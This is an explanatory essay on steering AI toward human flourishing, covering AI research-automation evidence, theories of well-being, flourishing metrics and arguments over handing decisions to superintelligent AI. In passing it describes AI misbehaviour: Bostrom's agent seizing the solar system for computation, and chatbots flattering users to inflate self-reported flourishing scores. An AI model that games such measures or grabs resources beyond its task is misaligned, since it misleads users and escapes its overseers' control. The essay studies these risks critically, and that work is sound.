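# Can AI Development Be Steered Toward Human Flourishing, and What Is Left for Human Leadership?

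## What would it mean to steer AI, and how much can AI already do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human intelligence, such as translating a letter, finding a bug in a computer program or proving a theorem. Most of the AI now in the news is large language models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train first on vast amounts of text and then on problems to solve. Connecting a model to tools (a web browser, a command line, rented computers) turns it into an agent, a system that can take many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one.

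AI agents now do part of the research that produces the next models. This makes the old worry that technology develops under its own momentum more literal. Whether anyone can still direct AI towards good human lives depends on what directing it would involve and how much of the thinking AI already does.

### What steering can change

Steering AI means deliberately changing how fast it develops, which systems developers build, how people use those systems, or which decisions people hand over to them, and ordinary organisations do all four.

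A software company changes the pace of AI deployment when it finishes a model in March but holds it back until June for more testing. A hospital influences the kind of system developers build when it commissions a program that only reads X-rays instead of buying a general-purpose assistant. A school changes the use of an existing system when it lets pupils practise French with a chatbot but bans it from graded essays. A bank limits the decisions it delegates when its software approves small loans by itself but passes every likely refusal to a loan officer, and the bank could change that limit without changing the software.

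Arguments about "stopping AI" often fail to distinguish between these. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' summary, the bill would ban one kind of system outright and pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist. Neither provision would settle what the bank's software may decide about a loan. Anyone who claims that AI can't be steered therefore has to say which of these things can't be controlled, because we might be unable to control the pace of development but still able to control how AI is used in loan decisions.

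### Carrying out a task, choosing, and setting the aim

People also use "cognitive work" to describe quite different activities. To run a city's bus service, for example, people have to write a timetable that fits forty buses to twelve routes, and choose between a few fast routes and many slow ones. They also have to decide what the service is for, such as getting commuters to work quickly or making sure that old people without cars can reach a clinic.

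The timetable is a task because we can say beforehand what would count as success, and then check. The route plans call for a choice because either would work, and someone must judge which serves the purpose better. Deciding the purpose is setting the aim, and there is no agreed standard for checking that answer. The boundaries are not sharp, since any long task includes small choices, and what looks like an aim to the timetable clerk is one option among several to the mayor. A usable test is whether someone had already set the purpose when the work began.

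With this distinction in hand, three terms that recur throughout the debate become easier to define.

An *aligned* AI system reliably pursues the aims its designers or users intend. This is difficult because people intend more than they ask for. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an agent whose makers ask it to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. As Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* retells the story, the agent converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to get as much computing power as possible for the problem. The agent does what it was asked to do, but its makers also wanted to go on living, and that wish was not part of its task. Alignment is faithfulness to an aim, so an aligned system wouldserve a bad aim if its user had one.

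*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. A program that beats every living chess player but can do nothing else does not qualify. Most discussions of a handover assume superintelligence. In a handover, people would, for their own benefit, give aligned AI control over the direction of society.

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems building better AI systems, each generation making the next. Definitions vary in how much human help they allow. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) describes a system that improves itself "with little to no help from humans", while Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's stricter sense, in which a model builds its successor fully autonomously. A laboratory where machines do all the engineering and a few people still decide what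 to build might meet the looser definition but would not meet the stricter one.

Anthropic has sketched three possible futures, which The Decoder summarised. In the first, progress stalls, which the company thinks unlikely. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people control the direction, so that a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic places itself on this path. In the third, recursive self-improvement becomes complete.

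### How much AI systems could do by the end of 2026

The best-known measure of how much AI can do is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. There are over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of them and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

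An average like this hides large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put that year's leading models at around 110 minutes. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cited METR's result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result supports the claim that the model is far ahead of its predecessors, but it is too close to that limit to establish how far.

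It also doesn't mean that the model can replace a person for two working days. METR compares models with people who come to the task cold, like a new hire or a freelancer, and who need longer than a colleague who knows the project. Each task also has a clear criterion for success that a computer can score, and METR reports that performance drops substantially when its researchers judge the work as a whole. The horizon measures the ability to carry out tasks, and isolates it about as well as any measure yet devised.

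Reports from inside the AI companies cover messier work, but the companies are reporting on themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio counts the work people hand to agents and gives little indication of how many researchers the agents could replace.

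The same OpenAI post describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training after a security incident. It also reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This does not contradict METR's 16 hours, because the two organisations measure different things. METR's agents work alone on problems with a clear end point. OpenAI's researchers give their agents real problems, and may step in because the agent has gone wrong or because they have thought of something better.

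Like METR's figure, the "intern" label describes task work. OpenAI says people still set the priorities, choose which ideas and findings to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, stop or release a system. It also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text. This is weaker evidence of human direction than it seems, because dropping a project takes one sentence while writing its code takes thousands of lines. Agents could therefore influence many decisions even if very little of their text is planning.

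Eleven days later, Anthropic published a comparable account of itself, reporting that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from end to end after a high-level prompt from a person, who supervises. Raj reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

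Anthropic's method for producing these numbers calls for some caution. Its staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and Slack messages from July 2026 and grouped them under 542 headings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people and machines did each task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so Anthropic was using its own product to rate that product. The 26% figure could still be right, and the rise since February is too steep for a small bias to explain, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the true figure is 15% or 35%.

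At AL4, AI again carries out tasks and makes the choices that come up along the way, but the aim comes from the high-level prompt. That would change only at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would identify the problem, work out what needs doing, and then build, test and deploy the solution with no person involved. Anthropic found no such work in anything it measured.

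Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the better next step in a research session. According to gentic.news's account of the June paper, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the comparison covered only steps within a session that someone had already started for a reason, and Anthropic still counted choosing which problems matter and sensing when an approach is a dead end among people's strengths.

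The most careful outside test suggests that the second of those strengths is real. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables has drifted away from what a model was built to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the submissions, after months on the same problems, graded the agent's results as conference reviewers would.

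The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, and had also reviewed the literature. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents also started from hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they judged their research poorly. One had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and one then treated a few failed attempts as proof that nothing could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

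The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the reviewers listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. In the terms used above, the researchers set the aim and the agents managed the tasks, but the work failed because of the choices that fall between the aim and the tasks. This is consistent with Anthropic's 64%, because picking a good next move is a different skill from noticing that a long series of moves has led nowhere.

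This evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew that a machine had written the text, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures are less likely to come from a quirk of one model or set-up. They planned to test newer models as well, and a result from the summer of 2026 may not hold for long because the field is moving so fast.

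Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture in Bostrom's story. Bernhard Riemann had posed it in 1859. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two groups from the Lean community declared their "full confidence" in the proof the next day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, they had confirmed that the code proves the original statement and rests on no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

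As of early December, the proof was almost certainly right, but nobody fully understood it, including Alpöge. No complete version for human readers had appeared in a journal, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether its rules allow for a proof like this one.

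The division of labour bears on steering. Alpöge chose the approach, steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes Alpöge's four-page note as saying that near the end it "far outpaced me". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces remarks to the New York Times in which Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The proof is therefore evidence of how well AI can carry out a task. This task was the hardest yet, and it involved a great many choices that Claude evidently made well.

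Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, thinks this carries over to much other work. He argued in an essay soon afterwards that AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, and that the remaining limits on AI are specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, and no longer intelligence, as The Free Press Journal reports. The two rejected papers suggest otherwise, because the agents handled the plumbing well but showed poor judgement. Wang may prove right about later models. But Lean rejects every false step in a proof immediately and with almost no effort, so a model can try thousands of bad arguments without harm. Most work has no such check, and the agents in the rejected papers had only reviewers, whose advice they had to weigh.

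People still set the aim in all of these cases. OpenAI's staff set the priorities, the NeurIPS researchers wrote the questions, and Alpöge pursued a problem that mathematicians had prized for 167 years. None of these cases tested whether people set aims better than AI does. It is hard to see how anyone would score such a test, since no tool can check a decision about what a bus service is for the way Lean checks a proof.

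## What is human flourishing, and can it serve as a target?

Most people would say the reason to build AI is to help people live better. Human flourishing is a life going well as a whole. Philosophers usually discuss it as well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Money is good only for what it can buy, whereas friendship may be good in itself. AI can clearly help produce means such as money, but whether it can also supply things that are good in themselves depends on what a good life consists of.

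### Five accounts of a good life

Philosophers generally sort theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) traces this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Aristotle's account and the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum don't fit neatly into any of the three.

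To compare them, suppose AI systems do all paid work well and governments share out the proceeds. Ana, a pharmacist, has lost her job to one of these systems. She has a generous income, excellent medical care and all the free time she wants.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Ana's world could be superb on this account, with treatments for chronic pain and depression and endless entertainment suited to her taste. If she felt useless, a hedonist would count the feeling as a loss, but a drug or a more absorbing hobby could make up for it.

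Desire theorists care about whether people get what they want, and many count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. AI could satisfy Ana's desires for travel or a bigger kitchen, but not her desire to be the person her patients depend on, because they no longer depend on her. It might also change what she wants, and a system that leads people to want what it supplies would score well on a crude version of this theory.

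On an objective list theory, some things are good for Ana whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and autonomy. Abundance would give her time for friends and a patient tutor in any subject, but she gains knowledge only if she understands what she is taught, and a machine's discovery is not her achievement. The standard objection to these theories is that nobody can say why an item belongs on the list.

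Aristotle thought that flourishing was activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. He compared it to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to someone who competes, not to the strongest spectator. AI could provide wealth and health, which are equipment for this activity, but people would still have to do the activity themselves. Ana would also have fewer occasions to practise some virtues, such as generosity with money, if nobody were poor. Aristotle would not have mourned the loss of her job, though, because he valued leisure above labour. In the *Politics*, he imagined looms that wove by themselves, so that masters would need no slaves.

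Sen and Nussbaum ask what people are actually able to do and be. In Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person both go without food, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play, planning one's own life and having some control over one's political and material surroundings. Sen prefers to leave the list to public debate. Ana can do far more than most people alive today, but her income depends on whoever controls the AI systems. If she has no say over those systems, she lacks the control over her surroundings that Nussbaum lists, even if the payments never stop.

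### Is directing one's own life part of flourishing?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument that pleasant experience is not enough for flourishing. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank does nothing. If only experience mattered, we would have no reason to refuse.

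But people may refuse simply because they prefer the life they know. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, only about half chose to leave. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence than Nozick supposed, although a hedonist still has to explain why so many would give up a pleasant life for an unknown one.

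Nozick also described a "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever result you would have produced. This is closer to what AI offers. If Ana had one, her patients would really recover and her friends would receive kind letters, so she would not be living in an illusion. But the machine would be doing these things in her place, so she would not be living her own life. Nozick found this the most disturbing feature of such machines.

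Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) helps explain what is missing. It defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces something. Winning the lottery doesn't qualify because it depends on luck, and tying your shoes doesn't because it takes no effort. Much of an achievement's value lies in the exercise of will and reason, so climbing a mountain can be an achievement even if a cable car runs to the top. Ana's efforts would therefore still have value if an AI could do better, but asking the AI for the result would not be an achievement.

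John Danaher reaches a more optimistic conclusion in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks paid work is bad for most people and that we should welcome its end. He worries, however, that automation outside work could cut the link between what people do and the things that matter in the world, such as scientific discovery. He prefers a life built largely around games and virtual pursuits, in which people set themselves challenges and develop skills. Such a life keeps the difficult process in Bradford's definition but gives up much of the importance of the product, so it may not satisfy someone who wanted to cure malaria.

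In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would remain if technology could do everything better than we can. Losing our jobs would be only shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, exercise is pointless because a pill keeps us fit, and even parents have to wonder whether a robot would do better. Some purposes would survive because they require a particular person. If Ana's daughter wants her mother at the school play, no machine can attend in her place. Bostrom also thinks people could adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game.

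A hedonist can still treat directing one's own life as only a means to enjoyment. The other accounts treat it as at least partly an end, though desire theories do so only for people who want it. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) takes a strong version of the second view, arguing that reasoning, creating and forming relationships are constituents of flourishing, so we cannot "outsource" them without giving up flourishing. It concludes that AI's benefits are mainly instrumental, while many of its threats are intrinsic.

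That contrast is too sharp. A medicine is only a means, but a child who survives because of it gets a whole life of reasoning and friendship, and people can delegate their tax returns without flourishing any less. The argument does show that people need some substantial part of their lives to be their own doing, but not that they need to run society, since Ana could raise children and write poems under a government run by machines. Whether she has a right to a say in that government is a separate question.

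### Measuring flourishing

VanderWeele and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which measures flourishing in six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The program treats the first five as ends and financial security as a means to them. Its questionnaire has two questions for each domain, which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, they rate how satisfied they are with life as a whole and how much they agree with the statement "I understand my purpose in life."

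The largest study to use it is the Global Flourishing Study, a survey designed to follow the same people for five years. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round, which surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries across all six populated continents. Average scores ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, with the United States at 7.11 and the United Kingdom at 6.79. The researchers warn against ranking countries by these scores, because people in different countries may understand the questions and use the scale differently.

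Two results bear on Ana's world. People in richer countries tended to report less meaning, though we cannot tell from the study whether wealth is the cause. People looking for work averaged 6.51, compared with 7.20 for employees, and the gap ranged from 1.50 points in the United States to 0.09 in Kenya.

The second result leaves the dispute about work open. In *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, Case and VanderWeele side with Pope Leo XIV, whose 2026 encyclical on AI describes work as a normal path to maturity and fulfilment. They conclude that welfare payments would not be enough without meaningful work. But retired people in the same survey averaged 7.32, slightly more than employees. These averages are not adjusted for age, and older people tend to score higher anyway. Still, the results fit Danaher's view at least as well as the Pope's. Wanting a job and not finding one goes with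 a worse life, but not having a job may do little harm if a person has an income and a respected place in society. Nobody has yet surveyed a country where almost everyone is in Ana's position.

The study is also losing participants. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) adds mainland China, which raises the first-round total to 207,919, and reports that 62.0% of participants answered the second survey and 53.6% the third. In Hong Kong, only 12.9% answered the third. Those who stayed after the first round were older and better educated, and weighting the data did not fully correct for the difference in education. On average, more than a year passed between a person's first and second surveys. This record is respectable for a study of its size, but a government or company could hardly use the study to adjust an AI system that changes every few months.

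### Designing AI for flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI development should explicitly aim at flourishing. It compares today's safety research to psychology during most of the twentieth century, which learned a great deal about mental illness and much less about living well. In its view, a model can pass every safety test and still flatter its users or waste their time. A common training method makes this worse. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones, but people often prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to understanding.

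The proposed remedy applies at every stage of a model's development and use. Developers would choose more training text that shows good reasoning and care for others, and train the model to recognise when to disagree with a user and when to step back. With a longer memory, the model could give a user's considered plans more weight than passing impulses. Developers would then test whether its users become more capable over months. Suppose Ana is learning Portuguese. A system that translates all her messages does what she asks, but one that lets her try first and then corrects her also helps her learn to manage alone. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second kind of help "scaffolded success", and they want users to choose which kind they get.

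This is a research agenda, and most of the tests it needs don't exist yet. Current flourishing benchmarks mostly score single answers, so they are of little use for measuring how a person's life changes over a year. Laukkonen and colleagues also decline to choose between theories of well-being. They suggest that virtue helps people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. This often happens, but the theories conflict in the cases where a designer needs help. If Ana finds grammar tedious and only wants to chat with her cousins in Lisbon, a hedonist would give her the translator, while an Aristotelian might give her the lesson.

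Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further and offer a formula. They add up scores for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, with weights that society would have to choose, to get a total *F*. The "Return on Flourishing" of a project is then

*RoF* = Δ*F* / *C*

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the cost. The change has to be measured against what would have happened anyway. If staff at a firm rise from 6.8 to 7.0 after it introduces an AI system, while staff at a similar firm without the system rise from 6.8 to 6.9, only 0.1 of the gain counts.

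A ratio has a drawback when AI makes things cheap, because an app that lifts everyone's mood very slightly for almost nothing could have a higher return than a new hospital. Ruan and colleagues therefore treat a positive return as necessary but not sufficient. They would normally approve a system only if four further conditions hold: no important dimension falls below an agreed floor, no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss, the result survives reasonable changes in the weights and measures, and no feasible alternative does better.

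The main example is an imaginary company that uses AI to redesign about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the proposed rules, the company would have to change the design and measure the results again. It could, for instance, guarantee retraining or give workers a say in the design. No one has yet tried the method in a real company.

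Ruan and colleagues also propose that AI systems maximise *R* = α*Π* + β*F*, where *Π* is profit or another conventional goal, *F* is flourishing, and α and β are their weights. As society grows richer, β would approach 1. But they say their measure of flourishing is not ready to serve as an AI's reward function, and they are right, for reasons that go well beyond missing data.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

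In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The general version, now known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Part of the problem arises even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions of a chatbot and releases the one whose users report the highest flourishing. Each score is the true effect plus some error. If the true effects and the errors are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, we should expect only half of the winner's lead over the average to be real, because picking the highest score favours versions whose scores were raised by error.

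The larger danger is that a capable system will find ways to raise the score without improving anyone's life. All 12 questions in the Harvard measure rely on self-reports. One asks people to rate the statement "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", so a chatbot that praised its users' character could raise the score without making anyone kinder. A person in Nozick's machine who believed she was healthy, loved and doing important work might answer 10 to every question. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and others in which people spent three weeks using chatbots that differed in how much they flattered users. Those with the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with their in-person interactions and were more likely to return to the chatbot.

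Adding other data helps because flattery doesn't affect some measures, such as blood tests. Ruan and colleagues want to combine surveys with records such as sickness absence, partly because surveys are too slow for companies that adopt AI quickly. But they acknowledge that such figures can be ambiguous. If more people use a mental-health service, it may mean more people are in distress, or that more of those in distress can get help.

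Defenders of flourishing measures reasonably reply that AI systems already pursue worse targets, such as engagement and revenue. They can also make a measure harder to game. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Ruan and colleagues describe, combines its scores with a geometric mean so that one excellent result cannot hide a terrible one. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30. Setting a minimum score for each dimension has a similar effect.

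None of this stops a system trained on any of these measures, including the 12 self-reports, from learning to produce the right answers without making people better off. It is safer to keep the measure out of training and use it only afterwards, as schools keep exam papers from students until the exam. Independent researchers could then check whether people are doing better. This protection weakens if developers keep revising the system until it passes.

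### Whose idea of a good life?

Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to decide what counts as flourishing. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about the good life, so the state should not use its power to promote one view of it. Under this principle, known as liberal neutrality, a government should secure basic rights and useful resources and leave people to decide what to do with them. An AI system that advises a billion people can promote one view of the good life almost as effectively as a state can.

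Religion shows how quickly the problem arises. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attended services more than once a week had an average flourishing score of 7.67, against 6.86 for those who never went. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that rich societies may have neglected "spiritual pathways" to well-being. But if a chatbot designed for flourishing recommended going to church, many atheists would object, and so would believers who think that faith is not a wellness technique. *Who gets to define flourishing?* (2025), a critique by Willen, Williamson and Walsh that Padgett and colleagues cite, calls in its subtitle for "disentangling social science from theology" in this field.

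Even researchers who work closely together use different lists of what flourishing includes. The Harvard survey has domains for meaning and character. Ruan and colleagues, two of whom belong to the same Harvard programme, have spiritual and planetary well-being instead. Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative* describes a third list, which adds community. The lists overlap a great deal, but a company that maximised one would sometimes choose differently from a company that maximised another.

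Political perfectionists think that the state may promote good ways of living. Joseph Raz defended a liberal version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which governments should help people live autonomously by ensuring they have many worthwhile options. Perfectionists often add that neutrality is impossible in practice, and AI gives them a strong example. When someone asks a chatbot whether to spend their savings on a boat or on their brother's debts, it has to say something, and even a list of pros and cons reflects a judgement about what matters.

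Laukkonen and colleagues accept this, and admit that any choice of values will seem harmful to some people. They propose spreading the choice among many communities and institutions, so that no single company or government sets the values for everyone. They contrast this with China, where the law requires AI systems to follow the Communist Party's "core socialist values". They cite, as an example of public input, a project in which 1,000 people helped draft principles for an Anthropic model. But their proposal is not neutral either, because it would still anchor AI to values that leave room for liberty and disagreement, and some communities reject pluralism itself.

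People disagree much less about what ruins a life than about what makes one excellent. People with very different ideals can agree that an AI system should not leave its users lonelier, sicker or unable to pay the rent, and a hospital or an employer can turn down a system that does. Flourishing can therefore serve as a target when it is defined as a set of minimums that nobody should fall below, especially if these protect what people are able to do as well as how they feel. It works much less well as a single number to maximise, because the formula would have to set how much friendship counts relative to health, and people who agree on every minimum can still disagree about that.

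## Why should people decide if an AI would decide better?

When a city chooses between a park and a clinic, somebody has to decide how much friendship counts against health, and so far people have always decided this. Some AI developers expect that to change. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes a developer at a large AI company who sees no future after superintelligence except rule by a machine, which he hopes will be benevolent. He didn't want this outcome but thought nobody could stop it. In the same month, Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, responded by calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI systems, according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*.

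Suppose the city where Ana lives has an aligned, honest AI adviser whose plans have turned out better than the council's for ten years. No such system exists, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested judged even their own research badly. But a defence of human rule that relies on machines being worse will fail if they stop being worse. It is therefore fair to ask how much of each argument for the council would still hold if the adviser really were the better judge.

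### People know their own lives best

The most familiar argument is that decisions should go to whoever knows most about what is at stake, and each person knows their own interests and situation better than anyone else does. It follows that people should run their own lives, and that they should have a say in government, since officials can't otherwise find out what their policies do to people.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill relied on the first premise when he wrote that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about whole economies in 1945. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty, and Hayek thought no planning office could collect it all.

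Both men were writing about who has the information, and AI changes that. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell used a computer model to predict people's own answers to a personality questionnaire from their Facebook "likes" alone. The model did better than their friends did, and with about 300 likes it did roughly as well as a husband or wife. The study measured agreement with a questionnaire, so it doesn't show that the model could identify what was good for anyone. Still, a modern system with access to Ana's messages, bank statements and blood tests might predict how she would feel after a year in Lisbon better than she could.

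The second premise, that decisions should go to whoever knows most, would then give this decision to the machine. Ana would no longer decide, but she would still be an important source of information. The system would have to ask her what she wants, and she may not know until she has to choose.

Mill had another argument, which doesn't depend on knowledge. He thought a person's own way of arranging her life is best for her because it is her own, even if somebody else could have designed a better one. Joseph Raz later developed a more exact version of this argument.

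### Expertise and the right to rule

*Epistocracy* means rule by those who know most. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out the standard case for it in four steps:

1. Political questions have true answers.
2. Only a small elite knows them.
3. If the answers are true or false, those who know them should rule.
4. So the elite should rule.

The second step is more plausible for an AI than it has ever been for a human elite.

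Many defenders of democracy deny that political questions have true answers, or that anyone knows those answers much better than anyone else. Estlund accepts that some people do know better, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation you need, but her right to perform it comes from your consent. Since most people have never consented to their government, its authority needs some other basis.

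Estlund instead requires a political justification to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He leaves the list of disqualifications open, but it includes being crazy, being vicious and believing that one's own race has a right to rule others. Being mistaken is not enough to disqualify someone. Even if the Pope knew God's will, Estlund writes, a state could not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, because an atheist's doubts are qualified even if they are wrong. For any proposed expert, some qualified people will doubt the expertise, so no expert may rule because of it.

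This argument doesn't require people to be wise, so it may hold even against a wiser machine. Its weak point is the claim that qualified people will always be able to doubt the machine's judgement. If the city's AI had forecast bus passengers to within 2% for a decade while the council's own forecasts were off by 20%, a resident who still preferred the council's numbers would be hard to call reasonable. But closing the route to the clinic also takes a judgement about whose journeys matter, and accurate forecasts can't show that the AI is right about that. Estlund's objection is therefore much weaker when the AI only makes forecasts, but it keeps its force when the AI also chooses the aims. It would fail there too if every qualified person came to accept the AI's judgement about aims. This is possible, but the lasting disagreement about the good life that Rawls described makes it unlikely.

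Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe a related objection: a group of superior knowers may have biases that distort its decisions, even if nobody in the group intends it. An AI belongs to no social class, but it has learned more from some people's writing than from others', and one company's staff trained it. A biased model would lean the same way in every city that used it, whereas a biased councillor has only one vote in one city. We are assuming that the adviser still decides better than the council overall, so this is an objection to trusting it before anyone has checked it, and it weakens as the checks improve.

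Estlund thinks competence matters. If fairness were all that mattered, we could choose laws by flipping a coin, since no one would have more influence over the result than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convict just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, but the verdict binds him only because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to get it right more often than chance would. On Estlund's view, which he calls *epistemic proceduralism*, democratic laws have authority because they come from a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those everyone qualified can accept. He concedes that a more accurate procedure may exist.

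So people have to meet only a low standard, but they could still fail to meet it. If voters copied their ballots from a chatbot, the laws might be excellent, but the discussion between citizens that Estlund relies on would no longer be what made them good.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, explains in two steps why a better-than-chance procedure would create a duty to obey. First, an authority binds you as though you had consented if it would have been wrong of you to refuse consent. Second, it would be wrong to refuse a decent jury system, or a decent democracy, in a place that had none. Hall, in a dissertation for Arizona State University, objects that this reasoning favours whichever procedure best solves the moral problem at hand. If it is wrong to refuse jury trials because they keep innocent people out of prison, it is hard to see how it could be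 right to refuse an AI court that kept more of them out. Estlund's best reply is that some qualified people would reject the AI court, so the argument depends almost entirely on his acceptability test.

Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that the philosopher Jason Brennan argues against letting ignorant and irrational voters have power over others, rather than for giving power to experts. His argument would not automatically disqualify all of us once a superintelligence existed, because it faults bad voters for falling short of a standard, not for being second best. But the standard could rise. A surgeon who used the best methods of 1900 would lose her licence today, and a council might start to look negligent in the same way if it overruled a nearly infallible adviser on a hunch and people died as a result.

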